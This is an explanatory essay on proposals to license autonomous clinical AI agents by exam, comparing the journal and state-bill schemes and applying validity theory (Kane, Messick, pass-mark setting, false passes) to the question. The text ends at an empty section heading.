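# Can a licensing exam certify an AI agent's judgment?

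## What would it mean to license an AI agent by exam?

Licensing by exam means the law reserves a kind of work for people who have passed a test of competence in it. US states license physicians and lawyers this way, and the federal government licenses pilots in a similar way. Since 2025, several groups of physicians, health-policy scholars and state legislators have proposed licenses for AI systems that would act on a patient's case without a human approving each decision. Two of the proposals, both in major medical journals, would require the AI to pass an exam first. Others would grant the license on different evidence. The largest US physicians' organization rejects the idea that an AI can hold a physician's license.

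Alon Bergman, who wrote one of the two journal proposals with Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel, described how licensing might work in a 2026 interview with Penn LDI, a health-economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania. In his example, an AI model applies to provide primary care at a rural health center, one that has lost most or all of its physicians. It first takes the US Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), the three exams or "Steps" that American medical graduates must pass to get a license, plus any relevant specialty exams. If it scores at or above the median of recent human test-takers on all three Steps, it starts work in the clinic under supervision, much like a medical resident. Human clinicians review its cases until it has performed adequately on a set number of patients. Only then does it get a license, which is limited in scope. The license might let it take histories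 and recommend next steps at that clinic, but not prescribe without a clinician. The license lasts a year or two before it needs renewal, with monitoring throughout.

A patient who now waits weeks or drives for hours for care would instead have an online visit with an agent that takes a full history and works through the problem. The agent might resolve a routine case during the visit. It would refer any case that looks serious or falls outside its scope to a human.

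Even under a narrow license, though, the AI itself decides which cases look serious. If it mistakes the early signs of a heart attack for indigestion, it closes the case as routine, and no clinician hears about it until something goes wrong or a later audit happens to catch it.

### Terms

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions toward a goal rather than only answering questions. *Agentic AI in Healthcare* (Roberts and Kowalczyk, 2026) describes it as a loop. The system makes a plan, takes a step, checks the result and changes the plan if necessary. It keeps going until the task is done, or until it passes the task to someone else or gives up. Software that names the likely cause of a rash becomes an agent in this sense when it also issues the prescription.

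Judgment means choosing well when information is incomplete and goals conflict, and it includes knowing when to stop or hand the case to someone else. The American Medical Association (AMA) describes a physician's judgment as weighing evidence under uncertainty, balancing one risk against another, and fitting the decision to what the patient wants.

A license is legal permission to do a defined kind of work, which the state grants only to those who meet its requirements. Certification is weaker than a license. It is a formal statement that a person or system met a standard, and for people it is often voluntary. A US physician can legally practice without certification from a specialty board, though many hospitals expect it. A competence exam is a standardized written or practical test meant to show that a candidate meets the minimum standard for safe practice. The pass mark is the lowest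 passing score. Scope of practice is the range of tasks the license covers, the settings where the holder may do them, and how independently the holder may work.

For an AI, independence needs a finer scale. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose five levels. At A0 the system informs, and at A1 it advises. At A2 it prepares an order that a clinician must explicitly authorize for that patient before it goes out. At A3 the system acts within set bounds without anyone authorizing the particular case at the time, and A4 extends this to managing care adaptively. They assign a level to a task and its action within a workflow rather than to a model, so the same software can be at A3 for refilling a prescription and at A1 for changing one. They also hold that A1 or A2 may be the right level for a task to stay at. A license would start to matter much at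 what they call the delegation boundary, between A2 and A3, because a human still signs off on actions below it.

### Approving a product, licensing a practitioner

Until now, US regulators have mostly treated clinical AI as a product. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews it as "software as a medical device." The maker states an intended use, such as flagging high-risk lung lesions on a scan, and the agency reviews the evidence for that use. By late 2025, the FDA had cleared more than 1,000 AI tools this way, most of them for narrow, well-defined tasks, according to *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, 2025).

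To license a practitioner, the state tests them on a sample of the field and then lets them handle cases that nobody listed in advance. This only makes sense if performance on the sample carries over to the unlisted cases, that is, if the exam measures something like judgment.

Penn LDI explains in its account of the article why generative AI fits the product route badly. One company may build the underlying model, a second may fine-tune it and a third may add plug-ins, so it is unclear which is responsible for the result. The same system can also have many intended uses, such as reading an image, dosing an antibiotic and replying to a worried patient.

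Still, an AI agent could have legal autonomy without a practitioner's license. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let AI prescribe drugs without human sign-off. According to a resolution submitted to the AMA, the bill covers AI that the FDA has approved. Under that arrangement, the AI would need only product approval, based on whatever evidence the FDA chose to require, and would not have to pass a licensing exam as doctors do.

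### Two proposals with an exam

Bressman and colleagues published their licensing proposal in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025. They compare today's worries about AI, such as made-up facts and performance that drifts over time, with the late nineteenth-century worries about quack remedies and unevenly trained doctors that led to medical licensing. Their scheme has a counterpart for each part of the human system. "AI national board examinations," meaning technical validation against predefined competencies, would replace a degree and national boards. An AI "residency," a supervised pilot in health systems nationally accredited for the purpose, would replace clinical training. The license would list approved functions, the patient populations for each, and the degree of autonomy. Each hospital's AI committee would then decide which of those functions to allow locally, as hospitals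 now decide which procedures each surgeon may perform.

The system would be retested every year on updated benchmarks for each competence, and its operators would report its clinical performance to a "digital board." The board could put a system on probation, require a patch, or suspend the license, and would keep a public database of disciplined models. The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable under a restricted license or for higher-risk functions, and developers would take on liability as the system gains independence on lower-risk ones.

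Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel published their licensing proposal in *JAMA* in April 2026, citing a shortage of clinicians. In his interview, Bergman says that the number of clinicians limits how far AI can stretch the existing workforce, and that the only way to expand capacity is to let AI handle a slice of care with little or no supervision. The article's opening, reprinted in Hodges's *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), defines autonomous clinical AI as agents that make care decisions "without per-case clinician review." The license is therefore meant to permit decisions that no clinician reviews. Bressman and colleagues are more reserved, and think that letting AI practice independently "may still be a stretch."

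Bressman and colleagues want new tests written for AI and tied to particular functions, while Bergman and his co-authors would use the human exam with a higher passing score. The AI would have to reach the median, not just the human pass mark. About half of recent test-takers fall below the median by definition, and most of them go on to practice medicine. Step 1 has reported only pass or fail since 2022, so the exam's owners would have to make the underlying scores available. The human exam already exists, has a large human comparison group, and was written without any AI company's involvement. But it was designed to sort medical graduates, so it doesn't need to check for the years of schooling and hospital rotations they already have. An exam written for AI could avoid that problem, but nobody yet knows what score on it would be good enough.

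They would also put different institutions in charge. Bergman wants Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight inside the Department of Health and Human Services, funded by developer fees. Specialty boards and the bodies that accredit hospitals and residencies would help set its benchmarks. Its certification would bind the states, but they would keep control of scope, supervision and enforcement. Bressman and colleagues would ideally have a federal digital licensing board, so that developers need not apply to 50 states. The FDA would still do the premarket assessment, and state medical boards would handle discipline.

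In the interview, Bergman objects that a White House plan for voluntary review of powerful AI models would assess the model, while clinical risk arises where someone deploys it. His example is the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning system for severe infection, which he takes to show that good reports from a vendor do not guarantee good performance on a hospital's own patients. The same objection applies to any exam, whoever runs it, because an exam also scores the model. In his own scheme, the supervised period at the clinic has to catch what the exam cannot.

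### Two bills that license a company

A model bill for state legislatures from the Cicero Institute, a policy group set up by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, takes a different approach. *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) gives the license to an "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider," defined as a corporate or legal entity, rather than to the software it operates. Iowa legislators introduced a version as the Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766*, and Idaho had one too. Neither passed, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which circulates model bills among the states, puts the same model text in front of more legislators as the *Clinical AI Services Act*.

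The application section of the Iowa proposal has no exam requirement. It lists malpractice insurance equivalent to a human specialist's, fingerprints of owners and responsible staff, a surety bond of at least $50,000 and, for the more autonomous services, the name of a medical director. A separate section requires the new licensing board to adopt safety and performance benchmarks at the level of a "reasonably prudent" human provider in the same specialty. These benchmarks "may include clinically validated testing," along with error rates, results for patient subgroups and real-world outcomes, so the board could have chosen whether to require an exam.

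The timing of the benchmarks matters as much as their content. A company would have had to meet them before its first license only if its AI was "fully autonomous." The next level down, "supervised autonomous" AI, can generate and carry out a treatment plan, and can order prescription drugs other than controlled substances, so long as a licensed human "retains the ability to intervene." This condition does not require the human to approve each order. By Liu and Liu's definitions, much of this activity would be at A3, past the delegation boundary, and it could begin on a provisional license before the company had met any benchmark.

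Other provisions would make a demanding exam hard to introduce or easy to avoid:

- If the board missed its deadline (90 days, or 120 with an ethics review), the company would get a 90-day provisional license on its own sworn statement that it met the minimum requirements.
- FDA clearance for the same use would bring automatic eligibility for one class of license, and an unrestricted authorization in another state would normally bring a license without fresh proof of the initial requirements.
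- A rule that raised a "material barrier to market entry" would need two-thirds of the board and written findings that it was the least restrictive way to deal with a demonstrated risk. The Cicero text extends this explicitly to benchmarks and licensing conditions, which an exam would surely be.

The Iowa board could have required physicians to review a set number of cases before it relaxed supervision, which is close to Bergman's residency. But the bill lets a company serve certain patients regardless of such restrictions if they consent and a physician attests that they qualify. Patients can qualify by living in an area with an official shortage of health professionals. On a plain reading, a company could therefore serve the patient at Bergman's rural clinic without the supervised stage. The August version of the Cicero bill has a narrower exception, which lifts limits on geography, volume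 and site.

The Cicero Institute has a serious argument for leaving the exam out. It argues that patients will use AI whatever legislatures do, that waiting times and closed hospitals already harm patients, and that telemedicine and nurse practitioners gained acceptance through supervised use and measured outcomes. On this view, two years of data from actual patients is better evidence than any test, so the model bill makes every first license provisional for two years. A full license follows once performance matches human benchmarks, though a strong applicant can ask to move sooner. Patient data may well be the better evidence, but it has to come from the first patients to use the AI.

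| Proposal | Who or what gets the license | Exam | Other evidence | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bressman and colleagues | AI system, for listed functions | New "AI national board examinations" | Supervised pilot at accredited centers | Updated benchmarks every year |
| Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel | AI model, for a defined scope in one setting | USMLE at the human median or above, plus relevant board exams | Supervised deployment in the clinic | Every one or two years |
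| Cicero Institute | Company | None in the licensing conditions | Two-year provisional period, then human benchmarks | Annual performance reports |
| Iowa Legislature | Company | Optional part of the board's benchmarks | Provisional license of up to two years, then the benchmarks | Annual performance reports |

Licensing a company also makes it unclear who the candidate is, because a company can change its model overnight and keep its license, while a doctor is still the same person a month after the exam. The Iowa bill limits this somewhat by tying the scope of practice to the technical specifications that the company submitted. The bill would also require companies to keep a snapshot of every version they deploy, including the model's weights, for two years. The August version of the Cicero bill drops this requirement for components the company cannot access. Its example is general-purpose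 language models from outside suppliers, which would do the reasoning in many services.

### The case against

The AMA's opposition is narrower than its headlines suggest. In June 2026 it adopted a policy on standards of evidence, validation and explainability for AI that advises doctors. In October it published a framework for agents that take over clinical functions. *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the framework has four questions, which cover the tasks an agent may perform, the situations in which it may perform them and who is accountable. Its principle, which Bergman could accept, is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance." The framework even uses the word "licensure," but Nonalgorithmic points out that a footnote defines it as "authorization for an AI system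 to operate in a defined clinical capacity," which the AMA distinguishes from a license to practice medicine.

A month later the AMA announced a further policy under the headline "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI." Its press release, *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor*, distinguished AI as a tool that supports care from the practice of medicine. The two positions are compatible. If the state gave legal force to the authorization in that footnote, it would be a license in the ordinary sense, permission to do a defined kind of work that others may not do. The AMA accepts that kind of permission for AI, granted on evidence, but refuses AI the status of a physician, with the general right to practice and the duties that go with it.

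John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, bases the refusal on a distinction between automating medical tasks and automating the practice of medicine. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) contrasts this with an article arguing that generative AI already "rivals or outperforms" doctors at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing diagnostic tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. Whyte replied that performing a diagnostic test is not practicing medicine, which he called an art.

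If practicing medicine is more than performing a set of tasks, then an exam made up of tasks misses the rest for humans as well as AI agents. For humans, the state relies on other safeguards to cover the rest, mainly years of supervised training and the fact that a named person could lose their career. The distinction between practicing medicine and performing its tasks is therefore a good reason not to rely on an exam alone. It is a weaker reason to oppose a license for a limited function, such as taking patient histories in one clinic, because that license doesn't imply that the agent can practice medicine as a whole.

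The objection about accountability seems stronger. A physician's license attaches to someone whom a board can question and discipline. Nonalgorithmic argues that the Cicero bill instead licenses a company, lets software make the decision, and shields the medical director, the only physician in the structure, from automatic liability for what the software does. In an October 29 brief, the AMA proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's authority, information and ability to prevent harm. Developers would be responsible for design, health systems for deployment, and physicians for the judgment they can meaningfully exercise. An exam score doesn't determine who is responsible, so even an excellent agent could leave an injured patient with nobody to hold accountable.

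Each side also questions the other's motives, probably fairly. One stated purpose of the Cicero bill is to keep regulation from protecting the economic interests of existing professions. Its critics note that capping damages and requiring insurers to pay serves the economic interests of AI companies.

State medical boards, which issue the licenses, have not settled on a position. In April 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards asked them to take a proactive and standardized approach to AI (FSMB, 2024). It advised them to review how their states define the practice of medicine so that oversight reaches those who provide care, "human or otherwise" (quoted in JD Supra). That wording leaves open the possibility of non-human providers, which the AMA would rule out. *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (FSMB, 2026) says a new group will write recommendations or model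 guidelines for the boards. In November 2026, the federation and the AMA jointly published *AI and the Practice of Medicine*, a report on accountability. A Taiwanese news report, *美國醫學會攜手監管機構 啟動醫療AI法律責任與執照規範改制* (葉, 2026), summarizes its argument that legislators and courts built the present rules on licensing and negligence without AI in mind, and that the line between assisting a doctor and practicing medicine now needs a legal definition. Humayun Chaudhry, who heads the federation, stressed the patient's right to know who is responsible. The workgroup's draft guidance is due for public comment in December 2026, and the federation's delegates are to vote on it in April 2027, so boards will have no agreed guidelines before then.

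Some groups want the boards to act faster and to oppose certain AI systems. Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026), from 11 organizations, urged the federation to have boards oppose AI systems that renew prescriptions, pending further review. The organizations had in mind a Utah pilot that went ahead although the state's own medical licensing board had called for its suspension. Slides on the State of Utah's public notice site list the lack of any framework for competency, scope or oversight as one of the gaps in regulation.

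### Outside medicine

Law and aviation offer much less to compare. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration approves an airliner's design, including its autopilot, and separately tests the pilot on paper and in the air. The autopilot doesn't need a pilot's certificate because a certified human pilot remains in command. In law, OpenAI's GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam in 2023, but no state admitted it to practice law. A passing score is only one condition of admission, and the others, which include a character investigation and usually a law degree, assume the applicant is a person.

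For general-purpose agents, the nearest thing to a license is the "autonomy certificate" that Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and, at the highest level, observer. An outside body would certify the highest level at which a particular agent may run, given its capabilities and the environment it works in. The certificate is not a license, because it does not by itself restrict agents that lack one. Feng and colleagues also treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, since a developer can set a very able agent to ask permission at every step. On their account, a high exam score would not be a sufficient reason to let an agent stop asking.

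### Decisions nobody reviews

Both journal proposals require an AI to pass an exam and then practice under supervision before it works alone. The exam therefore has to justify letting the AI see patients at all, even with clinicians checking its work. Once the checking stops, confidence in the agent still rests partly on its exam score, especially for unusual cases that may not have come up during a few months in one clinic. Predicting how the agent will act in such cases from its test answers takes several separate inferences, which the measurement theorist Michael Kane arranged as a chain.

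Suppose an AI agent, consisting of one particular model with fixed instructions and tools, has passed a competence exam. Its developer wants permission for it to take a defined kind of action in a defined setting, and to decide when to call a human. Does passing justify trusting the agent with decisions that nobody reviews?

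## What must be true for an exam result to justify a license?

When a regulator licenses a candidate because of an exam result, it claims much more than the result shows. For example, it might conclude from a score of 78% that the candidate will treat patients safely. Testing specialists use the word validity for how well evidence and reasoning support such a claim, and most now hold that validity is a property of the claim, not of the test. The same score on a medical exam might be strong evidence that a candidate knows basic cardiology, a fair reason to let it work while a doctor checks every case, and a poor reason to let it work alone. So someone has to specify what the license will allow before anyone can judge whether the exam is valid.

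### Measuring what nobody can observe

Early in the twentieth century, testers thought of validity as a fixed property of a test. They usually expressed it as a single correlation between scores and some outcome (the criterion), as *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* recounts. That works well enough for a typing test, because an employer can count how many words a new typist types in a day. It works badly for judgment, because patients sometimes die after good decisions and recover after bad ones, and a doctor with few complaints may just have a pleasant manner.

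*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) discusses qualities that have no adequate criterion, which it calls constructs. A construct is an attribute that testers assume people have and show in their test performance. It gets its meaning from statements about how someone who has it will probably act in a given situation. For judgment, one such statement might be that a person who has it will usually ask more questions or call for help when vague symptoms have several harmless explanations and one dangerous one, before choosing among them. The paper calls the web of such statements a nomological network. Testers derive predictions from the network and check them, and when a prediction fails, something is wrong with the test, the theory or both.

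Their worked example is an imaginary test of how prone people are to anxiety. Scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed a psychology exam. That would be expected if the test measures anxiety, but also if it measures academic ambition. Further findings make ambition look like a poor explanation. Scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the person is, patients diagnosed with anxiety score highest, and scores are almost unrelated to career aims or social class. For an exam meant to measure judgment, the obvious rival explanation is that it measures recall of medical facts.

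Cronbach and Meehl also showed how to put rough bounds on how much of the variation in a test's scores reflects the trait it is meant to measure. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. At least 16% (0.40 squared) of the reliable variation in the creativity test's scores is then unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, creativity's share is tentatively at least 36% (0.60 squared), which puts it between 36% and 84%. To repeat this for judgment, testers would need a task that clearly requires judgment and a definition that separates judgment from knowledge. The definition may be harder to get, because a doctor needs to know something about hearts to show good judgment about them.

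Samuel Messick, a researcher at the Educational Testing Service, extended the idea of validity from what a score means to what people do with it. In *Evaluating Test Validity*, Shepard calls his 1989 chapter on the subject a landmark. Messick's 1995 restatement, *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, defines validity as an overall judgment of how far evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on scores, and it counts the social consequences of testing as part of the evidence.

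Messick also names two ways a score can mislead. First, a test can be too narrow, which he calls construct underrepresentation. An exam of clinical judgment would have this fault if it never let candidates hand the case to someone else. Second, scores can vary for reasons unrelated to what the test is meant to measure. For example, pupils who already know the passage on a reading test score too high. Cronbach and Meehl add that if coaching improves both test scores and schoolwork, the test may still measure intellectual functioning, but if it raises only the scores, the test measures it poorly.

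Michael Kane turned these ideas into a procedure in papers including one from 1992 and a fuller statement from 2013. Anyone who wants to use a test first writes out every inference between the candidate's answers and the final decision. They then look for evidence on each one, focusing on where the argument seems weakest. A bolder claim needs more evidence because it adds inferences, all of which have to hold.

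A rival school thinks this makes validity too much a matter of argument. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, propose that a test is valid for measuring an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Their definition makes validity a fact about the test, whether or not anyone has gathered evidence for it. An exam would measure judgment only if judgment exists and having more of it makes candidates score higher. This requirement is hard to meet, because a doctor might be careful with chest pain and careless with antibiotics, in which case there may be no single attribute called judgment for the exam to measure.

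For licensing, Kane's approach seems more useful, because a license is a decision and his chain of inferences ends in one. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that the word "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns, the support for a score's meaning and the support for its use. An exam can measure medical knowledge very well and still be a bad reason to let someone practice alone. But the point made by Borsboom and his co-authors also matters to a regulator. Suppose exam scores and safe practice are correlated only because good medical schools produce both. The correlation would be real among graduates, but a regulator could not use it to judge a candidate that never went to medical school, such as an AI agent.

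### One question about chest pain

A typical exam question describes a 58-year-old woman with diabetes who has had nausea and pressure behind her breastbone for two hours, since a heavy meal. An antacid has helped a little. The candidate must choose among a stronger antacid, a stress test next week, reassurance, and an immediate electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity. The right answer is the electrocardiogram, because relief from an antacid doesn't rule out a heart attack. Four inferences lead from this answer to a license.

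Kane calls the first one scoring. It goes from what the candidate did to a mark, here one point for choosing the electrocardiogram. It needs evidence that the answer key is right and that everyone sat the exam under the same conditions. The evidence for the answer key usually comes from research and expert agreement. Scoring also assumes that candidates have not seen the question before. Testing organizations know how to check most of this for a multiple-choice question.

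Generalization is the step from the questions on this exam to all the questions it could have contained. One right answer about chest pain might be luck. The evidence for this step is a large sample of questions, spread across the field according to a plan, plus statistics on how much scores would change if the candidate took another version. *Establishing the Validity of Licensing Examination Scores*, which applies Kane's framework to the licensing exam for osteopathic physicians, describes the requirement as appropriate sampling from the universe of test items. If a candidate would get 70% of all possible questions right, the typical error due to which questions are chosen falls from about 10 percentage points on a 20-question exam to about 3 points on a 200-question one.

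Extrapolation is the inference from performance on exam questions to performance in real work. In a clinic, nobody offers the candidate four options, one of which is correct. The patient may say she has indigestion and mention the nausea only if asked. She may bring up the pressure in her chest third, after a sore knee and a prescription renewal, and she may then refuse to go to the hospital.

In *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, a chapter in the standard reference work on educational measurement, Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025) regard scoring and generalization as well understood and extrapolation from exam to practice as much harder. They write that knowing the right thing to do on a multiple-choice test does not guarantee doing it in practice. Results in practice also depend on communication, professionalism, teamwork and whether patients follow advice, which exams mostly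 leave out.

Making the exam more realistic helps less than one might expect. Margolis and colleagues compare two ways to test whether a medical student can interpret heart sounds. The student could examine an actor with an electronic stethoscope that plays simulated sounds, or listen to a recording in an ordinary multiple-choice question. They think the recording probably measures the skill at least as well, with less effort. Extra realism is worth the effort when it brings in something that the construct includes and the plain question omits. In the chest-pain case, this might be having to find out about the nausea or decide whether to call a doctor.

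The last inference, use, goes from a conclusion about the candidate to a decision about the license. It needs evidence that the pass mark is set sensibly and that the harm from wrongly granting or wrongly refusing a license is tolerable. Two regulators could agree about what a candidate can do and still disagree about whether to license it, because one is licensing supervised work and the other is licensing work that nobody checks.

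### The candidates who fail never practice

The best evidence for extrapolation would show that candidates who pass later perform competently and that candidates who fail do not. Margolis and colleagues call this the gold standard but say it is "impossible to obtain" for licensing, because people who fail never get a license and so never practice. Two of the three authors work for organizations that run medical exams, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. Specialty certification allows more comparison because uncertified doctors can also practice, and many outcome studies of doctors make this comparison.

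Outcome data would also need to be validated. According to Margolis and colleagues, Kane gives little weight to correlations between exam scores and another measure, because that measure then needs its own validity argument. For example, if high scorers face less discipline from medical boards, someone still has to show that discipline reflects bad practice and not just which patients complain.

Researchers who study only licensed practitioners also face a statistical problem called range restriction. A correlation measures how closely two things vary together, from 0 for no linear relation to 1 for a perfect one. When the low scorers are missing, exam scores vary less, and their correlation with outcomes usually shrinks even if the exam works just as well. Similarly, height matters a lot for playing basketball well, but it predicts performance much less well among professionals, who are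 nearly all tall.

The standard correction estimates what the correlation would have been among all candidates:

R = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation among those who passed, and R is the estimate for everyone who took the exam. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread, and u is the standard deviation among all candidates divided by the standard deviation among those who passed. With r = 0.2 and u = 1.5, the top of the fraction is 0.3 and the bottom is the square root of 1.05, so R is about 0.29. Squaring each correlation gives the share of the variation in outcomes that is associated with exam scores, which rises from 4% among those who passed to an estimated value of nearly 9% among all candidates.

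The correction is often smaller than this. If scores follow a bell curve and only the pass mark removes low scorers, u reaches 1.5 only when the exam fails more than a third of candidates. For an exam that fails 5%, u is about 1.1, and a correlation of 0.2 rises only to 0.22. Anyone who attributes a weak correlation to range restriction should therefore say how many candidates fail, or how much selection took place before the exam.

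The formula also assumes that outcomes improve with scores at the same rate below the pass mark as above it, and that they vary equally widely around the trend at every score. Data from licensed practitioners can't test these assumptions. According to the theory behind licensing exams, a doctor who lacks basic knowledge is dangerous, while knowledge well beyond the minimum adds little safety. If that theory is right, outcomes get much worse as scores fall below the pass mark but barely change above it. Researchers would then find a weak correlation among licensed doctors, just as they would if the exam were useless, and the formula would understate how much good the exam does.

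When restricted scores or poor criteria make such studies impossible, Messick would put more weight on other evidence, especially on what the test measures and how relevant that is to the work. He requires a compelling argument that the remaining evidence is enough. He also thinks the most illuminating evidence may come from studying how candidates arrive at their answers, for instance by asking them to think aloud.

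Researchers can get around this gap with AI agents in a way they can't with human candidates. A clinic could run agents that failed the exam alongside its doctors and record what each agent would have done, while the doctors treat patients as usual. With enough agents across a wide range of scores, researchers could compare the decisions of those that passed with the decisions of those that failed. They wouldn't see how patients respond to those decisions, because the agents wouldn't be treating anyone, but they would learn a lot about the decisions themselves. But in the scheme that Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel propose, only agents that pass the exam go on to the clinic. Unless someone also tests the agents that fail, the scheme will have the same gap as human licensing.

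### Where the pass mark comes from, and what slips through

Most licensing bodies set the pass mark with some version of the Angoff method. Each member of a panel of experts estimates, for every question, the proportion of minimally qualified candidates who would answer it correctly. If a panelist thinks that 70 out of 100 such candidates would choose the electrocardiogram, the question adds 0.7 to that panelist's total. The pass mark is the average of the panelists' totals.

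Margolis and colleagues report that panelists find this difficult. Those who qualified long ago tend to expect too much of a beginner, and some panelists underestimate how thoroughly candidates prepare. Organizers sometimes show the panel how many candidates would fail at the proposed passing mark so it can reconsider. The task looks even harder for an AI agent, because no panelist has trained or worked beside a generation of minimally qualified agents.

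Wherever the pass mark is set, some incompetent candidates will pass, and these are called false passes. Suppose 1,000 candidates take an exam and 800 of them are competent. If the exam passes 90% of the competent candidates (720) and 20% of the others (40), then 760 candidates pass, and about 5% of those are incompetent. The exam also fails 80 competent candidates.

The number of false passes depends on the candidates as well as on the exam:

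| Competent among 1,000 candidates | Exam passes (competent / not competent) | Total who pass | False passes | Competent candidates who fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 90% / 20% | 760 | 40 (5% of those who pass) | 80 |
| 800, with a higher pass mark | 70% / 5% | 570 | 10 (2%) | 240 |
| 500 | 90% / 20% | 550 | 100 (18%) | 50 |

The higher pass mark removes most of the false passes, but it turns away three times as many competent people. The exam is as accurate in the last row as in the first, but nearly one in five of those who pass is not competent, because fewer of the candidates were competent. Medical graduates take their licensing exams after years of courses and ward work that have already removed many unsuitable people. Part of the reassurance in a doctor's passing score therefore comes from medical school. Nobody knows what share of AI agents applying for a license would be competent,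 so nobody can work out how likely an agent that passes is to be competent.

These figures are invented, and nobody has them for real exams. Margolis and colleagues explain that exam programs know some candidates near the pass mark end up on the wrong side of it, but can't tell which ones. Repeated attempts make false passes more common. A program may report 90% or 95% confidence in the accuracy of its pass/fail decisions, but this figure is about scores rather than competence. It means roughly that the program would have made the same decision in that share of cases if it had known each candidate's true score, the average over many versions of the same exam.

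A false pass can therefore happen in two ways. Some candidates get lucky with the questions, and a longer exam or a higher pass mark will catch many of them. Others know everything on the exam but lack something it doesn't test, such as the habit of asking about nausea, and a longer exam of the same kind will pass them again. Bergman's rule that an AI must reach the human median, instead of the ordinary pass mark, protects well against luck but much less against whatever the exam leaves out.

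A false pass also has different consequences for an AI agent than for a doctor. In the first row of the table, 40 unfit doctors would each treat their own patients, while 720 competent colleagues treated the rest. A single AI agent could serve many clinics at once, so if it passed despite being unfit, all those clinics would have the same unfit practitioner.

### Built to show minimum competence

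Testing organizations answer the complaint that licensing exams lack evidence of predicting performance by saying that the exams aren't meant to predict it. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the joint guidelines of the US professional associations for educational research, psychology and educational measurement (AERA, APA and NCME), supports this answer. ETS's *Validity for Licensing Tests*, a short guide to its exams for teachers, quotes the relevant passage from the 2014 edition, which says credentialing exams are "not intended to predict individual performance in a specific job." According to the passage, they provide evidence that candidates have acquired the knowledge, skills and judgment that effective performance requires. Their validation therefore depends mainly on content evidence, often expert opinion that the exam adequately represents the occupation.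 The passage adds that there are generally no measures of performance in practice for people who were refused the credential.

In *Evaluating Licensure Exams* (2023), Chad Buckendahl, one of Margolis's co-authors, told a California licensing board that an exam sets its standard at minimum competency and is "not about predicting success." He offered the driving test as a comparison.

In Kane's work on licensing, the exam tests knowledge, skills and judgment that are essential to practice, but in simplified form. Someone who can't handle the simplified version will almost certainly struggle with the real one. People who pass may still struggle, because real cases are messier and the job also requires things the exam doesn't cover, such as conscientiousness. Kane therefore doesn't treat a pass as a guarantee of good practice, and the argument is much stronger for refusing a license to those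 who fail than for trusting those who pass.

This defense is reasonable, within limits. Almost everyone would keep the driving test without believing that it shows who will drive well for the next thirty years. The defense also doesn't require evidence that the licensing system itself makes impossible to collect.

Justifying a license by the exam's content still involves some prediction. If effective practice requires the knowledge on the exam, then people who lack that knowledge must on the whole practice worse. That is a prediction about groups, though not about any particular doctor. Kane accepts that if practitioners with high passing scores did better than those with low ones, this would support the exam's relevance. Margolis and colleagues spend several pages on studies that link doctors' scores to their patients' outcomes, and conclude that performance on these exams matters to patient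 care, which suggests that content alone is not enough.

The minimum-competence defense is harder to apply to a license to make decisions that nobody reviews. Such a license rests on the claim that the holder will act safely when alone, and it is an explicit part of the defense that the exam was not built to support this claim. For doctors, other requirements are meant to fill the gap. In Bergman's plan, the supervised period would have that role for an AI. That period may include few rare cases, whereas an exam can include as many as its writers like. But a regulator who relies on the minimum-competence defense can't consistently use the exam to make up for the missing cases, because that would mean using it to predict how the agent will act.

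### Screening out the unfit, vouching for the fit

A licensing exam can be used to screen out unfit candidates or to certify those who pass, and people often confuse the two purposes. In the example with 1,000 candidates, the exam stops 160 of the 200 who are not competent, which makes it a useful screen. Whether it can also certify the 760 who pass depends on how much harm the 40 incompetent candidates among them could do.

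If a clinician approves every order, a false pass mostly wastes the clinician's time, though some mistakes will get past review and cause harm. A regulator might well accept a 5% chance of a false pass in that case. If nobody reviews the orders, the mistakes harm patients directly, and it may take a long time for anyone to notice. The regulator should therefore tolerate less error when there is no review, even though the exam and its error rates are the same.

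For screening, most of the evidence needed is about the exam's content. A panel of cardiologists can say with confidence that anyone who would send the woman with chest pain home with a stronger antacid should not be treating patients. They can say this without outcome data, and even if the exam doesn't cover everything a good doctor does. The main evidence they would still need is whether the exam fails too many candidates who would have been safe.

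Vouching requires all of that evidence, plus evidence that the exam and the regulator's other requirements together cover every skill whose absence could make a passing candidate dangerous. In the chest-pain case, those skills include asking about symptoms the patient hasn't mentioned and recognizing when to stop and call a doctor. Someone also has to show that candidates who choose the electrocardiogram on the exam order one for a real patient who is busy and fairly sure that the meal caused the pain. This requires observing candidates who passed, at work, on cases where the safe choice isn't obvious, because experts can't establish it by reading the exam questions.

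## Do medical exam scores predict how safely doctors practice?

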